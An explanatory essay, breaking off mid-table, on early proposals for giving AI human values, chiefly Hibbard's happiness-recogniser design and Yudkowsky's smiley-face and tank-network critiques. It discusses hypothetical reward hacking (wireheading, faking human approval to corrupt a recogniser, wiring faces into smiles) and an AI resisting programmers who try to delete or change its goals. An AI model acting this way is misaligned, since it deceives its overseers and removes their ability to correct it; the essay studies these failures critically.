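# Early proposals to give AI human values by learning from human text and judgments

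## What problem were these proposals meant to solve?

Value loading is the task of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) to have the values its makers intend as its own goals. Between about 2001 and 2018, a fairly small group of writers argued over how to do it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was among the first, and his most persistent critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later brought the problem to a much wider public. Almost all of them thought that programmers could not write human values in by hand, and several proposed that the machine learn them from people's reactions, from texts or from evidence about what people want. AI companies now train their chatbots partly in this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns to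 produce the sort of answer that people preferred in earlier comparisons. As a result, people are again debating the old proposals and the objections to them.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 20*, the 2015 notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader separated three tasks that people often conflate: working out what we want, writing it down formally, and making it what motivates the machine. Another replied that "value loading" refers only to the third. A team could therefore have a complete formal account of human values and still have no machine that acts on it.

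### Goals, utilities and rewards

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. If someone saves money to buy a boat so they can go sailing, sailing is their final goal, and the money and the boat are means.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treats the machine's final goal as a utility function, as most of these writers did. This is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent (whatever does the choosing and acting) tries to make as high as possible. A family that marks every flat on the market out of a hundred and takes the top one is using a crude utility function. Where outcomes are uncertain the agent has to weight the numbers by their chances. For each action *a*, in the standard rule that Bostrom sets out, it adds up the utility of every possible world *w* multiplied by the probability of that world given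 the action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. If a train has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth nothing, it scores 9 and beats a taxi that is certain to lead to an outcome worth 8. No real computer could carry out the full sum. A single monitor with a million on-off pixels has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, which Bostrom notes is more than the number of computations expected to take place in the observable universe. The utility maximiser is therefore an ideal, and the early arguments mostly concern what a machine close to it would do.

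Reward is a number the agent receives during training or operation and learns to increase. It is easy to confuse with utility, but a utility function can be about the state of the world, whereas a reward is a signal that arrives at the machine. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, warn that an agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may take over its own reward signal ("wireheading"), much as a pinball player who cares only about points might open the cabinet and turn the counter by hand. They note in a footnote that the machine they worry about has a utility function over states of affairs. Other writers distinguished reward from utility less carefully.

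In supervised learning, a system learns to label new cases from examples that people have already labelled. An email program, for instance, learns to spot junk from messages its users have marked as junk. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial which actions bring more reward. A dog learns to sit this way if sitting brings a biscuit, even though nobody shows it the movement. Several of the proposals combine the two methods by using human labels to train a component that then supplies the reward.

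### One machine, and one chance

The writers imagined a single agent that was very good at reaching a fixed goal, which is quite different from a chatbot. Muehlhauser and Helm (both then at MIRI) call it a "superoptimizer", meaning a machine that achieves its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They avoid the word "intelligence" because it carries associations of honesty and good sense. A superoptimizer with the goal of making paperclips would be excellent at making them, but its skill gives no reason to expect it to ever decide that it had made enough.

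They also expected such a machine to improve itself. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine more capable than its designers designs a better one, and so on. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, had a longer timeline than some, guessing that intelligent machines would arrive within about a hundred years. But he too thought that much more intelligent ones would follow shortly after the first, because intelligent machines would help with their own science and engineering. He expected one or a few very large minds to dominate, because a network becomes more valuable as it connects more people. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a single AI only for simplicity, and note that several AIs competing for resources might be even harder to predict.

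This picture creates a problem of timing. Bostrom, as quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, observes that an unintelligent agent may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value, but that if its makers wait until it is superintelligent, it may be able to resist their attempt "to meddle with its motivation system". The notes suggest that leaving the machine switched off until it is clever enough to understand us may not work, because it would probably get its concepts of human things by running for a while and learning about the world, and it needs some goal while it does so.

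A bad specification of human values is a fixable bug if people can test a machine, find the fault in its goals and correct it. Otherwise it is permanent, and the method has to work the first time. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore propose that programmers give the machine our goals before it improves itself beyond control, and they think this may be the only lasting solution. Much of the later disagreement comes from people who do not share the premise that such a machine could not be corrected.

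### The wish for a rescue

The best-known illustration of why one can't simply tell such a machine what to do involves a time machine rather than an AI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the Outcome Pump, a tiny device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. In Yudkowsky's coin example, heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, which changes the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. A history survives with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is its reset probability, so the final chance of an outcome is proportional to its ordinary chance times 1 − *r*.

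Now your mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot go in. The pump takes no English. It does have scanners and some pattern matching, so you hold up a photograph of your mother, let the device pick out her whole body, and set the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any history in which the user presses it is almost sure to reset. A burning beam falls on you before you can reach it. (The button penalises the pressing. It does nothing about the regret.)

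If you patch the wish to forbid an explosion, she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck instead. Later writers took up Yudkowsky's explanation of why the patching never ends. You object to the explosion because you foresee that it would kill her, and you dislike that, not because you have a stored rule against blowing up a building with your mother in it. So you add a clause forbidding it. Each clause records your judgment of only one way of getting her out, and the wish grows towards a table of your judgments on every possible way. A later retelling, *value is complex and fragile*, makes the same point with a cake recipe that has to warn the cook against squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

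Wishing for her survival would not be enough either. You also care whether she is burned, whether the rescue leaves her terrified, and, to a lesser degree, whether the family dog dies fetching help. You would not sacrifice a stranger to save her, and you might hesitate to sacrifice even a murderer. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgments have some finite description, but it need not be short, and he concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

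One fair objection to this story is that the pump multiplies ordinary chances, and rescues from fires are far more common than explosions that fling people clear. Suppose a rescue had one chance in ten and the explosion one in ten million. The explosion would be the likelier result only if the user's settings made it more than a million times likelier than the rescue to survive a reset. Yudkowsky's own example of graded settings, for a machine that produces money, is much gentler: $100 is ten times as likely to survive as $10. With settings like those, a firefighter would very probably have turned up. But the objection applies more to the pump than to the utility maximiser described on the previous pages. A utility maximiser picks whichever available plan scores highest, however unusual that plan is. If the score is distance, an explosion that it can reliably cause will score higher than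 a rescue by stretcher.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the story was about how much information human values contain, and so how much someone would have to get into a superintelligence for it to *want* the right things. He denies that it was ever a claim about what a superintelligence could understand or predict.

### Laws, theories and definitions

Critics objected to three obvious ways of writing values down. One was to impose laws, like the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Hibbard rejected this approach because laws are always ambiguous and take judgment to apply, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Muehlhauser and Helm add that rules can conflict or leave cases uncovered. They note that even a single rule can conflict with itself, as when a machine must never harm a human but every available action, including doing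 nothing, harms one.

One could also program in a moral theory. Muehlhauser and Helm test several by imagining a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce across the universe whatever consistent principles it receives. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie would fill space with copies of the smallest mind that can feel a single pleasant moment on a loop. Told to minimise suffering, it would kill everyone painlessly. Human desires are inconsistent and clash with one another, so the easiest way to satisfy them may be to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. The chapter calls these examples intuition pumps. They don't prove what a real system would do, but they show that philosophers have not yet produced a theory that one would be happy to see applied literally and without limit.

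Bostrom raised a more basic difficulty. Even if an AI's makers settle on happiness as its goal, no programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term. Defining it through other human concepts doesn't solve the problem, because those concepts must also be defined, until the definition consists of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Most of these writers also expected machines to become fluent in language only shortly before they reached general intelligence. Bostrom reported the common view that a machine with an adult's command of language would either match human intelligence in everything else or be "a very short step" from doing so. Yudkowsky, in a 2007 parable that *The world where LLMs are possible* quotes, counted learning from natural language on the Web among the confused routes to AI. On this view, a machine's understanding of language could not be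 used to give it human values, because by the time anyone had built a machine with that understanding, the dangerous machine would be nearly finished.

Bostrom gives one real case of a sensible instruction going wrong. On 6 May 2010, a large seller started a program to offload a great many stock-index futures, at a pace that depended on how easily the market absorbed them. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. Trading volume rose, and the selling program, which treated volume as a sign of a healthy market, sold faster. At the worst point, share values had fallen by a trillion dollars. Volume was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, and the two can diverge. Bostrom acknowledges that these programs were not especially intelligent and posed a different kind of threat from the one his book is about. A five-second automatic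 trading halt was also enough to steady the market, a kind of correction that would be impossible if there were only one chance to get the instructions right.

### Faces, books and evidence

If nobody can write human values down, people have to supply them in some other form. The proposals differ most in which form they use.

Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. More powerful machines would have that recogniser built in as the source of their reinforcement.

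Descriptions are statements, stories and other texts about what is good. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, thought Bostrom had made ethics look much harder than it is. He suggested choosing a set of admirable dead people whose biographies the machine has read, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine could not influence their opinions. One reader objected that the machine could still rewrite the biographies.

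A person's choices and judgments can also give a machine evidence about which values are the right ones. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes an agent, called a value learner, that assigns a probability to each utility function in a pool of possible ones and updates those probabilities with experience.

The choice of material affects what a clever machine can gain by cheating. If the machine is rewarded for smiles themselves, it can use any method that produces them, including ones that leave nobody happy. If it treats smiles only as evidence about what people value, a smile it has manufactured provides no information, and an agent that reasons correctly gains nothing from it. This is the appeal of the evidential approach in theory. RLHF does not fit neatly into either category, since it collects considered human judgments and then turns them into a reward for the system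 to increase.

Much of the debate took place on mailing lists and blogs. Yudkowsky published his own design for a benevolent machine, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in the same year as Hibbard's column, and the two men then argued for years. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard answered the charge that tiny mannequins would satisfy his recogniser as well as people do. He answered a version with smiley faces in 2006, and Yudkowsky returned to that version in *Magical Categories* (2008). *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, shifted the argument to machines that understand us perfectly well. Paul Christiano's ideas for value loading were on the reading list of *Superintelligence 21*, the following week's notes, before he and his colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Jan Leike and colleagues at the AI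 company DeepMind turned the approach into a general research programme in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018).

| Year | Text | What it put forward |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* | A goal system for a benevolent AI |
| 2001 | Hibbard, *Super-intelligent Machines* | Reinforcement from a learned recogniser of happiness |
| 2003 | Hibbard, mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky | Reply to the mannequin objection |
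| 2006 | Hibbard, reply to Yudkowsky | Reply to the smiley-face critique |
| 2007 | *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | No short wish is safe |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, *Magical Categories* | The smiley-face critique restated |
| 2011 | Dewey, *Learning What to Value* | An agent uncertain of its own utility function |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Helm | No existing moral theory is safe to maximise |
| 2013 | Bensinger, *The genie knows, but doesn't care* | Understanding values versus pursuing them |
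| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | A survey of ways to load values |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | A reward model trained on human comparisons |
| 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Reward modelling as a general programme |

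## Would a machine trained on human smiles pursue happiness or pictures of smiles?

Hibbard's 2001 column began one of the longest of these arguments. He revised the proposal more than once over the next few years, and in June 2006 he and Yudkowsky went through their disagreement almost line by line on public mailing lists.

### The original design

Hibbard began with how animals learn, which requires values that encourage some behaviours and discourage others. In animals those values concern things like food, reproduction and pain, and in people we call them emotions. Someone who can't write good laws for a machine can still choose its emotions. Hibbard wanted the machine's basic emotion to be unconditional love for all humans, meaning that it should want us to be happy and prosper.

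Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this recogniser into a much more intelligent machine, whose reward would rise when people are happy and fall when they are unhappy. This machine would also learn to predict the future, as investors were already using learning programs to predict securities prices, and its predictions of human happiness would become part of the reward. Predictions of people's health and wealth could be used in the same way.

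The design includes prediction because a machine that responded only to present faces would be a bad guardian. A child in a dentist's chair, for example, is unhappy now but better off next month. Hibbard (2002), in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, explains how the machine would handle this delay. Learning from a reward is hard when it arrives long after the behaviour that earned it, with many other actions in between. A machine that simulates events avoids this problem because the action and its result are close together in the simulation.

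Hibbard already saw some of the problems in 2001. If the reward were a single number such as average human happiness, the machine might raise it by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother who values each child and puts her energy where her children need it. A machine rewarded for being with people might force itself on those who would rather be alone, so he suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it. He also thought it should have no interests of its own, because people would not understand its thinking well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs.

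Asimov-style laws are ambiguous, so somebody has to judge how they apply, and in the 2002 paper Hibbard asked who that would be. The laws are no safeguard if the machines judge their own cases, but human judges will be overwhelmed by the complexity of the problems such machines deal with. He compared laws to expert systems, programs that try to reproduce a specialist's skill with fixed rules, and thought the real world was too complex for either. A mind learns judgment, and what it learns depends on what rewards it.

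The argument also counts against his own design, because a hard-wired recogniser is a fixed rule too. A rule learned by a program may well be better than one drafted by a committee, but once the engineers have frozen it, it has to handle cases that nobody foresaw, with no judge to correct it.

### A recogniser that keeps learning

By 2004 Hibbard no longer proposed freezing the recogniser. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he grants that supervised learning could produce a static recogniser, but thinks it safer to let recognition keep changing, since intelligent machines will themselves change the world. He describes two sets of learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to behave in the world, and is rewarded for human happiness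 as the recogniser currently judges it. He compares this with ordinary people, who respond to how others feel and keep learning to read them. Human happiness would be the only reward for outward behaviour, though internal processes could have their own rewards for predicting accurately.

This is circular, because the recogniser is trained on the agreement of people it already classifies as human. If it ever classified something else as human, that thing's agreement would count towards the next revision.

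Most of his other changes concerned how to add up happiness across people. In the same paper Hibbard proposed to keep the dead in the calculation at the lowest possible score. Suppose three people score 2, 8 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, an average of 6. If the machine kills the unhappy one, the survivors average 8. If the dead person still counts as 0, the average drops to about 5.3, so the machine does worse by killing. He also wanted unhappiness to weigh much more than happiness, and long-term happiness to weigh heavily relative to immediate pleasure. He regarded the details as political questions for an educated public to settle.

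Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, made long-term life satisfaction the target and borrowed a rule from the philosopher John Rawls, that the machine should try to raise the happiness of the least happy people. The machine should also take more computing power for itself only if it predicts a net gain in human happiness. Taken literally, the rule about the least happy would leave the machine with nothing to do after the first death, because Hibbard also placed the dead at the bottom of the happiness scale and nothing can make them happier. He noticed a similar problem with people who are inconsolably unhappy, and said that the machine must not neglect everyone else on their account, but he gave no formula for preventing it.

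Hibbard (2006), in an email of 7 June, listed six conditions that he thought any fair test of his idea should meet:

- The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning as people change.
- It counts the dead as maximally unhappy.
- It combines people's happiness in a way (such as averaging) that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number.
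- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models every person and what makes that person happy in the long term.
- It models how people's interactions affect the happiness of each.

### Tanks and smiley faces

The objection behind this exchange had used mannequins as its example in 2003, and later huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied in July 2005 that this assumed people would be better than superintelligent machines at recognising humans and their happiness, "which is absurd". In 2006 Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković and published in 2008. He used Hibbard's column as his example of a technical failure, a case where the code runs just as its programmers wrote it but does not do what they think it does. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, reproduces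 the passage.

Yudkowsky imagined a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units) that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. He asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile and, if so, whether a superintelligence hard-wired to that network would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He meant the answer to both questions to be yes. In an email of 6 June, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that Hibbard didn't believe his own proposal would destroy the world, "but I am arguing that it does".

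He explained in the same email that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and he needed a source from a peer-reviewed journal, not an email somebody had written in half an hour. Hibbard calls the piece a column in its first sentence.

Yudkowsky supported the objection with a story about tanks, told in full in *Magical Categories*. The US Army wanted neural networks to detect camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each kind until it labelled all of those correctly, then tested it on the remaining 100. It labelled every one correctly. The Pentagon soon handed it back, complaining that in its own tests the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the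 network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

The story's origin is doubtful. In the essay, Yudkowsky says he has seen several versions, some presented as fact, but has never tracked down an original source, and that the story "might or might not be fact". He names no researcher, date or report. In the 2006 emails, however, both men discuss it as something that happened. Hibbard refers to the US Army's "primitive neural network experiments", and Yudkowsky to the network "the army was using". The story should not count as evidence that a real system failed in this way.

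The story still works as an illustration. The network could not have classified 100 photographs correctly by guessing, so it must have found some rule that separated the two piles. But the test photographs came from the same batch as the training photographs and had the same flaw, so a perfect score on them could not show which rule it had found. Yudkowsky draws a standard statistical principle from this: past success does not guarantee success on new cases that come from a different context than the training cases.

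Many different rules can fit the same set of labels. An image of four pixels, each black or white, can take 16 forms. A rule that sorts images into "yes" and "no" gives one of two labels to each form, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If someone labels ten of the sixteen images, 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit. For any unlabelled image, 32 of those rules give "yes" and 32 give "no", so the ten labels alone provide no reason to choose either answer. Yudkowsky makes the same calculation for a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images, and the number of rules is 2 to the power of that number. A learner can generalise only because it prefers some rules to others before it sees any data. This preference, called its inductive bias, may not match what the person supplying the labels has in mind.

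Yudkowsky thinks people forget this because of what the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, which is mistaking a fact about someone's mind for a property of the thing they are thinking about. In a revised draft of the chapter that thanks Hibbard for his comments, Yudkowsky (2006) illustrates the fallacy with old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably never asked what a giant insect finds attractive, because to them the woman simply *was* attractive, just as a molecular smiley simply isn't a smile to us.

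### Fifteen labels and eighteen new items

In an email of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) described an AI that learns from fifteen items. People have labelled three of them, all smiles, as positive, and the other twelve, which are dogs, cats, boats and a car, as negative. Then "the AI grows up into a superintelligence" and meets eighteen more items. Some are familiar, and others are things it has never seen, including galaxies, nanofactories (factories that build at the scale of molecules) and tiny molecular smileys. The AI might have learned to label human smiles as positive, or to label anything in the shape of a smile as positive.

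| Kind of item | Labelled | Label | New | Rule "human smile" | Rule "smile shape" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | 3 | yes | 2 | yes | yes |
| Dog | 6 | no | 3 | no | no |
| Cat | 3 | no | 3 | no | no |
| Boat | 2 | no | 2 | no | no |
| Car | 1 | no | 0 | no | no |
| Galaxy | 0 | none | 3 | no | no |
| Nanofactory | 0 | none | 2 | no | no |
| Molecular smiley | 0 | none | 3 | no | yes |
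| All items | 15 | 3 yes, 12 no | 18 | 2 yes, 16 no | 5 yes, 13 no |

Both rules fit all fifteen labels, and on the eighteen new items they disagree only about the three smileys. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to sort the new items into two groups, and all of them are consistent with the original labels. Yudkowsky concludes that, before the AI sees the new items, it must already have the information needed to pick out the intended rule. If its makers don't understand how it sorted the original items, they can't predict how it will sort the new ones.

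None of the twelve negative items in the email version is a person who isn't smiling, so a rule like "any human face" also fits. A machine with that rule would pursue human faces whether or not anyone was happy. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky replaced the dogs with frowns, which rules out that possibility. That version has eleven labelled items and eleven new ones, and the two rules differ on two of the new ones.

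Adding smileys to the training set and labelling them "no" only helps with cases that somebody has thought of in advance. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, says something close to this remedy when he points out that even simple networks can be trained to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones. That is surely true, but Yudkowsky's essay gives another case, a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face. It also describes Terri Schiavo, who had catastrophic brain damage and was on life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because no one in ancient Greece was in her condition, and so the considerations her case raises would have played no part in how anyone labelled the pictures.

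The argument depends on the difference between telling two things apart and sorting them as people intend. Hibbard (2006), in his first email of 5 June, had objected that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build a recogniser that outdoes any human and that molecular smileys certainly won't fool. Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell them apart. To distinguish two photographs, a computer only has to check whether their strings of ones and zeros are the same. Sorting photographs into "plus" and "minus" is a different task, because nothing in a photograph of a tank marks it as a "plus". If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector from the same photographs, they would have thought that stupid too. In the essay, he adds that someone classifying artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only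 paint.

The distinction is sound, and Hibbard accepted at least Yudkowsky's wording. One of Hibbard's six conditions was that the machine "recognizes" people as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky said that Hibbard should have written "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard (2006) agreed in an email of 15 June that this was better.

But the example shows only that a learner *could* learn the shape of smiles rather than happiness. Whether a particular learner would do so depends on its inductive bias, and Yudkowsky's only support for expecting a bad one was the tank story and a general remark that supervised learning often runs into this problem.

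### Is it a contradiction?

Hibbard's main complaint was that the smiley-face critique contradicts itself. In his public reply, he said it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He had also asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning was supposed to fail at intelligence or at friendliness, and Yudkowsky answered friendliness.

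Yudkowsky had already answered the charge of contradiction in his email of 6 June, where he wrote that the AI "is not given the code, to look it over and hand it back", because the AI is the code. An employee who receives a strange instruction can ask what the boss meant, because doing what the boss wants is part of the job. Hibbard's machine has no instruction to interpret and does what increases the reward its recogniser supplies. It may correctly infer that its makers had something else in mind and still pursue that reward, just as you can know that a taste for sugar evolved in people who were short of food and still want the cake.

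Hibbard does not address this in either of his later emails, and his defence of reinforcement learning makes it harder for him to do so. In the public reply, he describes reinforcement learning as separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, greater intelligence improves the means but not the motives, and there is no contradiction in a machine that is very good at getting what a crude recogniser rewards.

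The recogniser could end up crude under the original 2001 design, because it came from "relatively simple machines" and went into a more complex one. In 2006, Hibbard assumed a recogniser more accurate than any human. These accounts are consistent only if the makers wait to build the recogniser until the technology is nearly good enough for a superintelligence, and neither the column nor the 2002 paper mentions waiting.

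Hibbard's complaint is much stronger when applied to his 2004 version. If the recogniser keeps learning and improves along with the rest of the machine, it would be strange for it to end up worse than a toddler at telling a drawing from a person. Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise that version. He now rejected hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure that it would inevitably go wrong. Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between the two versions. He kept the 2001 quotation but offered a footnote saying that Hibbard had changed the proposal.

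### Would a machine learn the human consensus?

Hibbard also objected that the tank network was irrelevant to his proposal, because one algorithm's failure shows nothing about reinforcement learning in general. He regarded reinforcement learning as the statement of a problem, which many different algorithms might solve. He counted evolution as an example, with survival and reproduction reinforcing genetic mutations, and the scientific method as another, with successful predictions reinforcing theories. He believed that human brains also work by reinforcement, using algorithms that nobody yet knew.

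Yudkowsky replied that anyone can escape criticism by appealing to a different algorithm that "in some unspecified way" doesn't have the problem. By that standard he could claim that Friendly AI only needs a computer program, and call the choice of program an implementation issue. Both have a point. Hibbard never proposed to use the tank network, and its failure is weak evidence about a better learner. But the two-dataset example applies to any learner, because it concerns what the labels leave open.

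Hibbard expected a good learner to fill the gap as people do, because people manage it with each other. We constantly depend on sharing categories, and although there are borderline cases, Hibbard thought almost everyone would agree that a molecular smiley is not a human. He concluded that an intelligent enough mind will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

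However, people may agree about smiles for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. In his draft chapter, Yudkowsky points out that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. He attributes this to evolution, which gave us all the same machinery. Two AI designs, he writes, might be less similar to each other "than you are to a petunia". If human learners agree because they share machinery, a machine with different machinery could fit the same examples and disagree with us about the next one.

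Hibbard could have replied by proposing to give the recogniser human-like biases. He wrote in his 2004 paper that evolution gave human brains prior biases that make their learning more efficient, and that the knowledge and techniques of AI research would have to supply them in an artificial brain. Yudkowsky was asking for this when he said that the makers must put additional information into the machine's "prior state". In the June emails, Hibbard instead argued from the existence of human consensus, which assumes that the machine will already have human-like biases.

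Still, the continuing agreement, unlike the fifteen labels, lets people correct the machine for as long as it runs. Once someone shows it a molecular smiley and says no, for example, that eliminates the "smile shape" rule. So Yudkowsky was too quick to say that the two versions did not differ in any relevant way. But the value of these corrections depends heavily on whether "agreement" continues to mean the agreement of actual people.

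### Agreement that a machine could fake

Yudkowsky raised that problem on 12 June. He applied the same argument to the 2004 design, and the result was "tiny molecular speakers" that chirp "Yes! Good job!" in place of human approval. The machine must also classify whether something is a person agreeing with it, so it can make the same mistake there. Hibbard quoted this passage in his reply of 15 June but did not address the point about fake approval, answering only that he had never said neural networks were the right algorithm for intelligence.

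His 2004 design partly addresses this problem. The process that is rewarded for agreement only learns to recognise things, while a separate process acts in the world and is rewarded only for human happiness. The part of the machine that could build little speakers is therefore not directly rewarded for their approval.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* describes a version that avoids this problem. The machine mass-produces things that its recogniser takes for programmers, and they say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. The faked agreement changes what counts as happiness, and hydrogen atoms are easy to make, so the process that acts in the world has a reason to fake the agreement. This exploits the circularity of the 2004 design, in which the first fake programmer to pass as human influences what the recogniser learns next.

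Whether a machine would actually do this depends on whether the acting process scores a plan to change the recogniser by the current recogniser or by the changed one. By the current one, a universe of hydrogen atoms contains no happiness, so the plan is worthless, but by the changed one it is the best plan available. Hibbard didn't specify which applies. His 2004 paper says only that the reward is happiness "according to the recognition criteria learned by" the recognising processes, which could mean either. Yudkowsky's objection depends on the machine using the changed recogniser, and he didn't argue that it would.

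### Corrections that come too late

According to Yudkowsky, the cases that would reveal the AI's mistake appear only when it is too late to correct it. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work correctly. It cannot yet cover the galaxy with molecular smileys, so nobody teaches it that they aren't smiles. Once it is a superintelligence it can make them, and then "your frantic frowns are outweighed" by a vast number of tiny faces.

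Hibbard did not address the timing in either of his later emails, though a recogniser that keeps learning is the natural place to look for an answer. Continued learning would help if the machine's ability to cheat grew gradually, because somebody would probably catch it holding a photograph of a smiling child up to its own camera, and could correct it, long before it could rearrange molecules. It would not help if the machine went straight from harmless to unstoppable. Yudkowsky's example assumes such a jump, as most of these writers did, but the emails contain no argument for it.

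"Outweighed" also implies a machine that adds up smiles, so that more are always better. Hibbard had warned against simple totals from the start, and several of his six conditions addressed this. Yudkowsky dismissed all six as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". That criticism is fair for the condition that the machine should recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, which assumes what is in dispute. Averaging doesn't do what Hibbard wanted either. If ten people average 5 out of 10, and the recogniser mistakes ninety molecular smileys for people scoring 10, the average rises to 9.5 although the ten people are no happier.

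The 2005 rule about the least happy does better. Making smileys doesn't help the least happy person, so a machine that followed the rule would have no reason to make them. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss the rule in the emails or the essay, and it isn't one of the six conditions in the email of 7 June. Taken literally, it still clashes with the condition about the dead.

Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds completely, and that the AI's concept covers every human facial expression that Hibbard would call a smile and no others. A powerful machine would then "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. Judging the machine by the least happy person's score would not protect the people who already exist, because fixing that person's face in a smile would raise the score. The problem remains even if the recogniser makes no mistakes, because a smile indicates happiness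 only as long as making people happy is the easiest way to get one.

Hibbard's recogniser took in voices and body language as well as smiles, and by 2005 the target was long-term life satisfaction. Each extra signal makes cheating harder, since a molecular smiley face has no voice and a person whose face was wired into a smile would presumably scream. An example whose only positive items are smiles leaves this out, which is a real weakness. But all these signals are outward signs, and a machine that can fake one of them might learn to fake the rest.

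### What Yudkowsky left open

Yudkowsky also left questions unanswered. He told Hibbard that reinforcement learning, as he understood it, was not enough to produce intelligence. Hibbard replied that its friendliness was then moot, because "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat." One could answer that a machine might get its intelligence from some other method and still take its goals from a learned reward. Yudkowsky had written only that reinforcement learning "is not the true Way" and that he didn't mean to discuss it then.

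Yudkowsky also offered no alternative. In *Magical Categories* he writes that the problem is "unpatchable" but not unsolvable, and that the solution is neither learning from human-labelled examples nor using definitions written by humans. He twice says that the deeper answers are beyond the scope of the essay. He had told Hibbard that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI*, his own earlier attempt, that he would still call correct.

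Hibbard eventually gave up the design for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and credited Dewey, among others, with describing the general problem. He still maintained that the smiley-face critique was wrong, but said it was now moot.

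## Can an agent treat its own values as something it has yet to learn?

Hibbard's machine would have pursued whatever its recogniser rewarded. Other writers proposed a machine that starts out unsure what its goal is. It assigns probabilities to several possible goals and treats what people say and do as evidence about which is right. Such a machine ought to welcome correction, because a correction is evidence about its goal. But whether it does depends on exactly how its makers set up this process, and several plausible setups fail badly.

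### Goals as guesses

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a 2001 design that he had disowned by 2006. In it, he explains why an AI that is certain of its goals would resist its programmers. Suppose the AI has three goals and the programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will work towards only two of the three things it now cares about, so its present goals are better served by stopping them.

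People are usually willing to change how they pursue a goal. Someone who takes the motorway because it's the quickest way to work has no reason to ignore a report that it is closed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be just as open to correction about its final goals. Its description of "Friendliness", his word for benefiting humans and not harming them, would be an approximation of something outside the machine, and the programmers' statements would be evidence about that thing.

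He illustrates this with numbers that he admits he pulled out of a hat. The AI starts out 90% sure that some action is Friendly, and it has expectations about how the programmers will react:

| | They approve | They object | They say nothing |
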